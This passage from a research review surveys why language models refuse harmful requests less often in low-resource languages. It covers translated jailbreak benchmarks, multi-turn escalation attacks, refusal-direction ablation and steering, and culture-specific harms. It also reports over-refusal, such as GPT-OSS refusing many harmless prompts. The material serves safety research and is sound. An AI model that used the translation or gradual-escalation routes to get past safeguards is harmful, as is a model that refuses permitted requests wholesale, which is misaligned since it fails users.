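MultiJail results also call for caution because the prompts have been public since 2023. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) tested six models, which refused 49% of MultiJail prompts outright, compared with 12% of prompts that people had newly written for the study. The team suspects that developers had used the public prompts to tune their models, but MultiJail prompts are also unusually direct, which could also help explain the gap.

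Neuwinger and colleagues provide more recent figures, from October 2026, for models that anyone can download. They tested the models on 200 prompts from HarmBench, translated into up to 60 languages, and 500 from WildGuardMix, translated into up to 44. The table shows harmful response rates, averaged across languages for the translated prompts.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
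|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Apertus-70B (Swiss AI Initiative) | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |

Apertus and Olmo both did worse after translation in nearly every language. GPT-OSS and Qwen show hardly any gap between English and other languages, while Llama did worst in English. Gemma did better in English on one prompt set and worse on the other, but its English rates are based on only about 13 harmful answers in one set and four in the other. GPT-OSS also refused 32% of the harmless prompts that the team derived from HarmBench and 45% of those from WildGuardMix, so its low harmful response rate partly reflects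 a general tendency to refuse. A good English score is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave in other languages, but large gaps are no longer typical.

### Longer conversations

Marx and Dunaiski's second test used 55 conversations in which a person works towards a harmful request over several turns. The results were very different from those for single prompts.

| Language | Lowest rate of any model | Highest rate of any model | Average |
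|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 83.6% | 72.7% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% | 78.2% | 69.4% |
| Swahili | 41.8% | 70.9% | 62.3% |
| Zulu | 21.8% | 58.2% | 49.1% |
| Xhosa | 21.8% | 58.2% | 45.7% |

Onuoha and colleagues associated this kind of weakness with the lack of native multi-turn data in languages such as Swahili. But English had the highest average, even though it has by far the most data. If a shortage of data in African languages were the main cause, English should have held up much better. A shortage of long conversations in the training data, in any language, fits these results better.

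However, the test is inconclusive. The 55 conversations came from a collection of 537 that red-teamers had already used successfully in English. This selection raises the rates overall and may raise the English rate most. The single prompts also contained different requests from the conversations, so comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Singhania and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. They began with a single prompt, had another model write the user's next four messages in response to the target model's answers, and translated the exchange as it went along. Averaged over the four larger models they tested, the harmful response rate in English rose by 15 percentage points, from 21% after one turn to 36% after five. In Japanese it rose by 28 points, from 34% to 62%. German started out about level with English but was 7 points higher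 by the fifth turn, a difference that a test with single prompts would have missed.

The team attributes the increase to safety training that consists mostly of short English conversations, but this is a hypothesis because they had no access to the models' training data. Part of the increase also comes from how they counted. They treated a conversation as harmful from the first harmful answer onwards, so each extra turn could raise the rate but never lower it.

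They also found that 54.7% of all conversations produced a harmful answer within five turns, compared with only 6.6% of those that began with a refusal. Most of the failures therefore came in conversations in which the model answered the opening message. Blunt opening requests are probably harder to pursue in any case, but the result is what one would expect if models had seen few training examples in which an acceptable conversation gradually becomes harmful.

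### Low harmful response rates without better refusal

Zulu and Xhosa have the lowest harmful response rates in the table of conversations, but this doesn't show that the models are safer in those languages. Marx and Dunaiski also found more irrelevant and garbled answers in Zulu and Xhosa. If a translation system garbles a harmful request, the model's answer probably won't address it, which lowers the harmful response rate without any refusal. This protection would be missing when a user writes the language well.

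Hmong was an extreme case in the 2023 results. GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the Hmong prompts and gave unclear answers to two thirds of them. Its harmful response rate was 29%, little more than half the rate for Zulu, but among the clear answers, harmful ones outnumbered refusals by about six to one. In some unclear answers, GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the prompt into English, and in one it mistook a computer script for a theatre script.

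A model's weakness in a language can also lower its rate of harmful answers. In the MultiJail team's tests, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to only 1.3% of the Bengali prompts, but 40.6% of its answers were irrelevant or unnatural. When the team translated the jailbreak instruction itself out of English, GPT-3.5's average harmful response rate fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drops in the low-resource languages. The team guessed that the model no longer fully understood the instruction.

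The effect of translation quality is less certain. Marx and Dunaiski report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and the success of the conversations. Correlations that high suggest that they compared averages for a handful of languages, which may also differ in other ways. They then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves. The average harmful response rate rose by 12.3 points in Xhosa and 12.7 in Zulu, which they take as confirmation that poor translation had held it down. But it also rose by 15.3 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. The speakers could adapt to the model's answers, and they tested only three of the seven models, so better translation may explain little of the increase.

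For single prompts, machine translation usually produces about the same harmful response rate as human translation. On MultiJail, GPT-3.5's average rate was 11.2% with machine translations and 10.2% with human ones. Singhania and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in Italian, Arabic or Thai. In Bengali, machine translation changed the rate more, but by less than 5 percentage points.

The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, trained on text in 35 European languages. The team tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version with harmful prompts in English, Spanish and Catalan. Its harmful response rate in Spanish was similar to or lower than its rate in English. Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere, had a lower rate in English. Neither model had gone through preference training.

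The grader was Llama Guard 3, which Meta had not trained on Catalan. The team read a sample and found plainly harmful Catalan prompts, and some Spanish ones, that it had labelled safe. A low rate in Catalan could therefore just mean that the grader missed the harm. The contrast in Spanish is more informative, because the same grader judged both models and its errors alone would not easily produce opposite patterns.

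### Preference training in English alone

Researchers cannot tell by comparing finished models how much of the models' behaviour in other languages comes from English examples, because the developers may also have used examples in other languages. Some researchers have therefore trained their own models and controlled the language of the examples.

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models to prefer the non-toxic of two continuations for each of 24,576 English prompts. They then gave the models the beginnings of toxic texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3. The effect was smaller in the larger models, probably because the team adjusted less than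 2% of those models' weights.

This is strong evidence that English training can change a model's behaviour in other languages, but it concerns toxic text, not refusal. The models were given passages to continue, and could succeed by continuing them in a milder tone. To refuse, a model has to identify a request as harmful and give a different kind of answer. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work in which refusal of malicious instructions carried over poorly.

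Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested refusal directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages and pairs machine-written harmful prompts with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started with two Llama 3.1 models that someone else had modified to remove their tendency to refuse, then applied preference training with different mixes of languages. The table shows average harmful response rates on 1,400 test prompts per language. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

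| Training data | 8B model, high-resource | 8B model, lower-resource | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

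Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. After English-only training, the 70-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of prompts in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 0.05% in English. After training in all 12 languages, the Slovenian rate was 1.5%. But the 12-language training set also had 12 times as many examples, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of data.

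The 8-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, with English-only training leaving fewer harmful answers in the lower-resource languages than training on the mix of all 12. The team also trained this model on one language at a time, with 2,889 examples each, and English gave the lowest average rate of harmful answers. After English training, 6.2% of answers to Latvian prompts were harmful, compared with 8.1% after Latvian training. Latvian training left 35% of answers to English prompts harmful.

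The experiment may make English-only training look better than it is, for two reasons. The starting models had learned to refuse before someone removed that tendency, so a few thousand English examples may have restored an ability that already covered several languages. English-only training also reduced the share of the smaller model's answers that were in the user's language, by nearly 40 percentage points for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. GPT-OSS-20B, which the team tested without further training, stayed at or below 2% in every language, but its refusals were nearly always in English, even when the user had written in another language.

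RefusEU leaves out half of the European Union's 24 official languages, including Irish and Maltese, and it has no African or Asian ones. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports an experiment that used MultiJail to test some of the missing languages. After safety training in high-resource languages only, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 5.9% of the prompts in a translated version of AdvBench but to 23.4% of those in MultiJail, so the apparent success of the transfer depended heavily on the test.

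### Why a gap can remain when most of the training carries over

These results are compatible because English-only training can greatly reduce harmful responses in another language and still leave far more of them than in English. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it cut the harmful response rate in English from 81.1% to 0.05%, a reduction of more than 99.9%. In Slovenian the rate fell from 73.3% to 19.8%, a reduction of 73%. Most of the effect carried over, but a Slovenian prompt was still hundreds of times more likely to get a harmful answer than an English one. A study will therefore report successful transfer if it compares a model before and after training, but a serious gap if it compares languages in the finished model.

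English training seems to carry over better to languages that a model processes internally in much the same way as English. Li and colleagues found units in mGPT that, across many languages, responded to toxic prompts and made toxic words more likely. Training in English reduced the activity of these shared units, so its effect extended to other languages. The improvement was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which the team attributes to a weaker match with English. They measured the match by testing how well a model's internal representations could pair a sentence with its translation, and the result correlated strongly with how far the training carried over to each language.

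Transfer can also depend on the language in which a model learned to refuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) studied refusal directions, which are patterns of internal activity linked to refusal. It found that directions taken from languages where a model already refuses well influence its behaviour in many other languages, while those from languages where it refuses badly do not.

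## Why do models refuse less in languages with little data?

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in Amharic for two likely reasons. It may fail to detect the harm, perhaps because it processes Amharic poorly. Or its internal activity may differ between harmful and harmless requests without that difference leading to a refusal. The answer looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the model probably has to learn much more Amharic. In the second, it may need only a few examples of harmful requests paired with refusals.

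Researchers try to tell the two apart by studying a model's internal activity, which requires access to its weights. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models released in 2024. Some newer models show hardly any gap between languages, so the findings are better evidence of how a gap arises than of how large it is today.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The second explanation only makes sense if a model can represent an instruction as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found distinct patterns for harmfulness and refusal in models. Researchers had often assumed that a model's refusal direction also represented harmfulness. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern tended to make models interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Strengthening the refusal pattern tended to make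 them refuse straight away, without changing whether they interpreted the instruction as harmful.

### The harmfulness direction

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, 3,584 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Researchers usually take the list at the very end of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Aziz and colleagues average these lists over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones. They then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to a length of 1:

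v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ stands for an average and the double bars for length. The result, v, is the harmfulness direction. To score a new prompt x, they multiply each number in its list, h(x), by the matching number in v and add up the products, an operation called projection:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose a model represented each prompt as a list of only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, −3) for harmless ones. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt at (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 3.2 than to the harmless average's score of −1.8.

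Despite its name, this direction may reflect refusal as well as harmfulness. If a model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, the difference between the averages will contain both signals. Other researchers calculate a direction in much the same way and call it the refusal direction. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Aziz and colleagues calculated one from ten high-resource languages and removed it from the models' activity. Refusal of harmful prompts in those languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

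### Refusal in 23 languages

The prompts for this work came from PolyRefuse, a dataset that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They took harmful prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and used Google Translate to translate them into 13 languages besides English. Aziz and colleagues added nine more languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Khmer, and tested three models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language.

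| Model | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless prompts refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| **Average** | **87.9%** | **78.9%** | **43.9%** | **9.8%** |

Refusal rates vary widely within each tier. Llama refused only 57.0% of the harmful prompts in Japanese, a high-resource language, and 50.5% in Korean. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2%, while Qwen refused 22.9%. Qwen refused harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates in Yoruba (43.5% and 39.8%) and Amharic (4.4% and 5.4%). The grader counted garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals.

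Aziz and colleagues then scored every prompt on the direction from the high-resource languages. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far above 0.5. In several cases, a model refused few harmful prompts in a language despite a high AUC. A complete lack of information about harm therefore cannot explain many of the failures.

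### How a low score can prevent refusal

Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages in all three models. They could still score higher than harmless prompts, but not high enough to trigger a refusal.

Suppose, for example, that prompts' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a model refuses any prompt that scores above 2.

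| Prompts | Average score | Refused with a threshold of 2 | Refused with a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 3 | 97.7% | Over 99.9% |
| Harmful, low-resource language | 1.5 | 15.9% | 93.3% |
| Harmless | 0 | Under 0.01% | 6.7% |

With the threshold at 2, the model refuses almost all harmful English prompts but only 15.9% of those in the low-resource language. The scores still separate harmful from harmless prompts in that language very well, with an AUC of about 0.98. Lowering the threshold to 0.75, halfway between the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts, raises the share of harmful prompts refused to 93.3%, but the model then also refuses 6.7% of harmless ones. A developer would want to lower the threshold only for that language, because in English the model would refuse the same share of harmless prompts and almost no additional harmful ones.

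If the model did not recognise the harm, no threshold would help much. Suppose the harmful prompts in the low-resource language averaged only 0.25. With a threshold halfway between that and the harmless average, the model would refuse 60% of the harmful prompts and 40% of the harmless ones.

### Resetting the threshold with 64 examples

Aziz and colleagues tested whether a correction of this kind works in real models. They built a simple classifier from ten directions learned in high-resource languages and calibrated it on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. When the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, they strengthened the harmfulness direction in the model's activity. Otherwise, they removed it. They didn't change the model's weights, so any improvement had to come from abilities it already had.

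The table shows the average selectivity (harmful minus harmless refusal) in the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

| Model | No intervention | Classifier from high-resource languages only | With 64 examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the 64 examples, average refusal of harmful prompts across the three models rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%. For Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came without any examples in the target language, but Llama became less selective without them.

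The models still did not refuse about a third of the harmful prompts, and the reasons varied by model. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94% of these prompts as harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of them as harmful, but strengthening the direction did not produce a refusal. The most extreme case was Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier identified 83.6% of the harmful prompts but the model refused only about 32%.

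A wrong threshold cannot explain that result. One possible explanation is that Qwen can't write a usable refusal in Amharic. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers read several models' answers and found severely corrupted Amharic script in Qwen2.5's. The grader would have counted such answers as failures to refuse.

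### Weaker separation outside English

Wang and colleagues' earlier causal tests on the original 14 languages suggest instead that models use much the same refusal signal in every language where they refuse reliably. When the researchers removed a refusal direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts, three models stopped refusing almost entirely in the other languages too. Strengthening the English direction increased refusals. Gemma's rate of non-refusal fell to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

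If the signal is shared, something else must explain why models refuse less outside English. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's average distance from its own group, a, with its average distance from the other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama, English scored 0.50, while German, Thai and Chinese scored between 0.22 and 0.24. English also had the highest score in Qwen and Gemma.

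This is consistent with the high AUCs, because AUC depends only on each prompt's position along one direction, while the silhouette score depends on every way in which prompts differ, including topic and length. The low-resource prompts in the worked example have an AUC of 0.98, but if they also varied by the same amount in 99 other ways unrelated to harm, their silhouette score would be only about 0.02.

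The silhouette score also predicts refusal poorly. Yoruba scored higher than German in both Llama and Qwen, yet Llama failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts formed a compact group without being well separated from the harmless ones.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova added three more languages to PolyRefuse and tested Qwen2.5-14B on them. The original PolyRefuse paper counts every answer that isn't a refusal as "compliance", whether or not the answer is harmful.

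| Language | Compliance | Compliance after strengthening the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | Not reported | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Compliance was close to 90% in Bashkir and Tajik, the two languages where the groups overlapped most, as one would expect if the model didn't recognise the harm. The causal test is harder to interpret. Strengthening the direction supplies the signal from outside, so it should produce refusals whether or not the model recognises harm. It worked only partly in Bashkir and Tajik, which suggests that the model also has trouble turning the signal into a refusal. Aziz and colleagues similarly found that low-resource languages needed a stronger push than high-resource ones.

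Ivanova also found signs that the information is present in other layers of the model. The study measured separation at layer 30, which worked best for English, but the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. Measuring at layer 30 may therefore underestimate the separation in both languages. The translations also leave some doubt, especially the Bashkir ones, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian and Turkish. The results support the first explanation for these two languages, but only in one model.

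### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

PolyRefuse makes recognition look easier than it is, because its harmless prompts are ordinary instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones. A model could separate the two groups by topic or tone without recognising harm. Balani and Panda (2026) raised this objection to the work of Aziz and colleagues in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, and tested it. They trained one classifier on the model's activity on English prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, and another on its activity on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts in alarming language and 200 harmful counterparts. They then applied both classifiers to translated prompts without training them on the other languages. The table shows the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B.

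| Language | Everyday harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With everyday harmless prompts, the classifier worked almost perfectly in every language. With XSTest, it still worked well in the high- and medium-resource languages but did much worse in the three low-resource ones, and in Amharic it was close to guessing. A second model, Aya Expanse, showed the same pattern.

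Resetting the threshold can't fix this, because AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold is. If the scores followed bell curves like those in the worked example, a model using the best threshold for Swahili would refuse about 71% of the harmful prompts and 29% of the harmless ones. For Amharic, it would refuse about 54% and 46%.

Poor translation could produce the same result, so Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same on this check, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation quality therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect. However, many XSTest prompts depend on English words with double meanings, such as "kill". A translation can lose the harmless sense and still look accurate when translated back into English.

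Another possible cause is the way models divide text into pieces. Qwen uses more than eight pieces in Telugu for each word of the English original, and splitting a sentence so finely may weaken the signal at its end. Languages split into more pieces tended to have larger drops. But Qwen uses slightly more pieces for Hindi than for Amharic, and Hindi's drop was only a sixth as large. With only nine languages besides English, Balani and Panda could not separate this effect from that of the resource tier.

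These classifiers also have trouble within a single language. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested five classifiers on pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. Their AUCs fell from at least 0.996 on broad data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original thresholds, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged between 69% and 99% of the matching harmless ones. Yet they did well on the harmless XSTest prompts, which suggests that even Balani and Panda's high English scores may overstate how well a model recognises harm.

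### Recognition in a different form

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) trained a separate classifier in each of 18 languages instead of relying on one from English. The study replaced the harmful phrases in 385 AdvBench prompts to make harmless counterparts with the same structure and length. It tested Llama, Qwen and Aya models and sorted the languages into four tiers. With ordinary translations, the classifiers' AUC was at least 0.85 throughout the upper three tiers. It dropped in the lowest tier, and in the later layers it approached 0.5, or chance, for Yoruba and Zulu.

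Refusal broke down at a higher tier than recognition did. Llama failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful prompts in the top tier but more than 70% in the two lowest. Ifebi and colleagues therefore propose that each explanation applies to different languages. In the third tier, which includes Hindi, Turkish and Swahili, models usually recognise the harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal. In the lowest tier, recognition also begins to fail.

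Swahili is an exception within its tier. Qwen and Aya failed to refuse about 95% of the harmful prompts in Swahili. Harmful and harmless prompts were also less distinct there than in Hindi or Turkish. A classifier trained on Swahili could still tell them apart, but Balani and Panda's classifier trained on English did less well. This suggests a third possibility, that a model distinguishes harmful prompts in Swahili but represents harm differently than in English, so its refusal mechanism is only partly triggered.

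Ifebi and colleagues offer some evidence that the pattern separating harmful from harmless prompts in English carries over poorly to languages with little data. They treated each language's pattern as a direction and measured its angle from the English one. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees in the best-resourced languages and nearly 90 degrees in those with the least data, where the English pattern would detect almost nothing. But two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a badly estimated pattern would give the same result. The harmless versions of the prompts also lack the alarming words of the harmful ones, so a classifier could tell them apart by learning those words.

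Oppong and colleagues found even less of the English signal in African languages. They had native speakers correct machine translations of Do-Not-Answer, an English set of risky questions, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They then measured how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless prompts remained in each language. Less than 10% remained in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and the figure was negative in six of these. Swahili in Llama was the exception, with 27%.

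These results are hard to reconcile with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues report for some of the same languages. Part of the reason may be that the teams used different directions and layers. Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone and give their main results for layer 16 of every model. Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages and chose, for each model, the layer where the direction most influenced refusal. The prompts also differed. Oppong and colleagues did not run causal tests, and they warn that the way models break up Amharic words may have distorted the measurements.

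They also describe a case in which Mistral gave a coherent, grammatical answer to a harmful request in Swahili. They take this as a sign that the model understood the intent but did not connect it to refusal. The answer shows that the model understood what the user wanted, but not that it recognized the request as harmful, which is the point in dispute.

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) investigated why the signal might depend on language. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into thousands of simpler features, to find features that predict a harmful answer and features that identify the prompt's language. The two kinds of feature pointed in partly similar directions in the later layers of Llama and Qwen, but were mostly distinct in Gemma. When the researchers switched off five harm features while the models answered Hindi prompts, all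 three models gave fewer harmful answers. Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma kept answering in Hindi.

This may help explain why Gemma's refusals held up best in the 23-language test, since a signal that is less tied to language should carry over more easily. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from three models and none of the eight languages Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied is low-resource. The paper also contradicts itself on whether features linked to harmful answers or those linked to safe ones depend more on language. It shows more clearly that English shared the fewest of these features with other languages, which makes English a questionable choice as the only source of refusal examples.

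### Which explanation fits which languages

In high- and medium-resource languages, the better explanation is that models recognize harmful prompts but fail to refuse them. The models separated harmful from harmless prompts well in Hindi, Arabic and Vietnamese, even when the harmless ones sounded alarming. Llama's low refusal rates in Japanese and Korean probably have the same cause, although nobody tested those two languages with alarming-sounding harmless prompts.

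Why models refuse less in low-resource languages depends on the model as well as the language. Gemma refuses most harmful prompts in Swahili and few harmless ones, so it must recognise much of the harm. Qwen seems to fail both to recognise harm in Swahili and to act on it, since it refuses few plainly harmful prompts and its internal activity doesn't reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound similar. In Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, the evidence favours the explanation that models recognise harm but fail to act on it, though this evidence comes only from tests with everyday harmless prompts. The evidence that models fail to recognise harm is strongest in Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu. That explanation is plausible but less certain in Bashkir and Tajik.

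When a model recognises harm but doesn't act on it, a small amount of data could be enough to fix this. Sixty-four prompts were enough to calibrate a classifier, and in Gemma a calibration from one low-resource language worked almost as well in the others. In Llama it carried over much less. However, the prompts only adjusted a signal in a finished model. None of these studies retrained a model, so it is still unknown how many pairs of prompts and refusals would achieve the same effect through training.

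If a model doesn't recognise harm, making it refuse more could make it less useful without making it much safer. For example, after the intervention with 64 examples, Qwen refused 87.2% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba but also 48.6% of the harmless ones. Such a model probably needs more ordinary text in the language to understand requests better, as well as harmful and harmless prompts that use similar words. Native speakers would have to write many of these prompts, because translation often loses the double meanings that make a harmless request sound dangerous.

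## Do models refuse harms that are specific to one country or culture?

Even a perfect translation of an English prompt set leaves out harms that its writers never considered. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scam based on *jeonse*, a Korean system in which tenants pay a large refundable deposit in place of monthly rent. Translating English prompts about fraud would not produce this scam. Adapting prompts can change their names and settings, but it doesn't add risk categories that the English dataset lacks. *CultureGuard* (2025), for example, has 386,661 items in nine languages and uses the same risk categories as the English dataset it was adapted from.

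Some of the missing harms depend on a local meaning. *SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a green hat, a harmless gift in most places, is offensive in China because it suggests that the recipient's partner is unfaithful. Outsiders may also miss the meaning of local euphemisms for suicide. Other harms depend on history. A rumour that one religious group has damaged another's shrine may sound like gossip to an outsider, but it can incite violence in a town where the two groups have fought before.

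A prompt can also be harmful in one country but not in another. Canadian reviewers for *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) examined translated prompts about copyright violations. One concerned T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". Its copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help with a violation there.

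### Training on global and local harms

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) collected local harms directly by paying native speakers of English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino to write prompts covering nine kinds of harm. The resulting Aya red-teaming dataset has 7,419 prompts. The writers labelled each prompt global if people almost everywhere would recognise the harm, or local if understanding it takes knowledge of a culture or its history. One local example is a Filipino question that presumes the Badjao, an indigenous people, should not go to school. To understand its full force, a reader has to know that the education system has left the Badjao out.

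Local prompts make up 34% of the dataset, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Some of this variation may come from the labelling, since the writers had to guess what people elsewhere would recognise as harmful.

The team then used the dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model in six of the languages. They took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language, had another model write variations, and collected two answers to each prompt. GPT-4 chose the better answer. This gave 5,457 safety examples, which the team mixed with 30,000 general-purpose ones, so safety examples made up about 15% of the total.

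The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning on the better answers with direct preference optimisation, which they applied to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. On prompts translated from English, fine-tuning alone reduced harmful answers by 56.6%. Fine-tuning followed by preference training reduced them by 54.7% and gave slightly better answers to everyday requests. Preference training alone did worse on both measures. On prompts written by native speakers, harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic but only 32.1% in French, where harmful answers to local prompts increased.

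The team also trained versions on only global or only local safety examples. The table shows results after fine-tuning followed by preference training. The original model's figures are calculated from the reductions the team reported.

| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | About 26% | About 36% |
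| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Global and local | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global examples alone more than halved the harmful answers to local prompts, so a model can learn to refuse many local harms without seeing examples of them. But training on local examples alone worked best, even for global harms. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the model learns much the same thing from both kinds of example, but this doesn't explain why adding global examples made the results worse. After fine-tuning alone, the three versions differed by less than 2 percentage points on either kind of prompt, so the advantage of local examples may depend on the training method.

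These rates are probably too low. In a sample of the original model's answers, native speakers judged 56.7% harmful, while GPT-4 judged 30.8% harmful. For the version with fine-tuning and preference training, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. Both sets of ratings show a large improvement, but GPT-4 missed about half of the harm that native speakers saw, and it may have missed a larger share in the local prompts.

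The experiment is dated because it used a 2024 model, but a later one also found that training works well against local harms. In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model, on 2,014 prompts with safe answers, all in formal Indonesian. The prompts covered both general harms and harms specific to Indonesia. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on a test set of 500 prompts per language, 123 of which were specific to Indonesia.

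| Test prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia-specific, formal Indonesian | 46% | 9% |
| General, formal Indonesian | 38% | 6% |
| Indonesia-specific, Javanese | 49% | 12% |
| General, Javanese | 36% | 8% |

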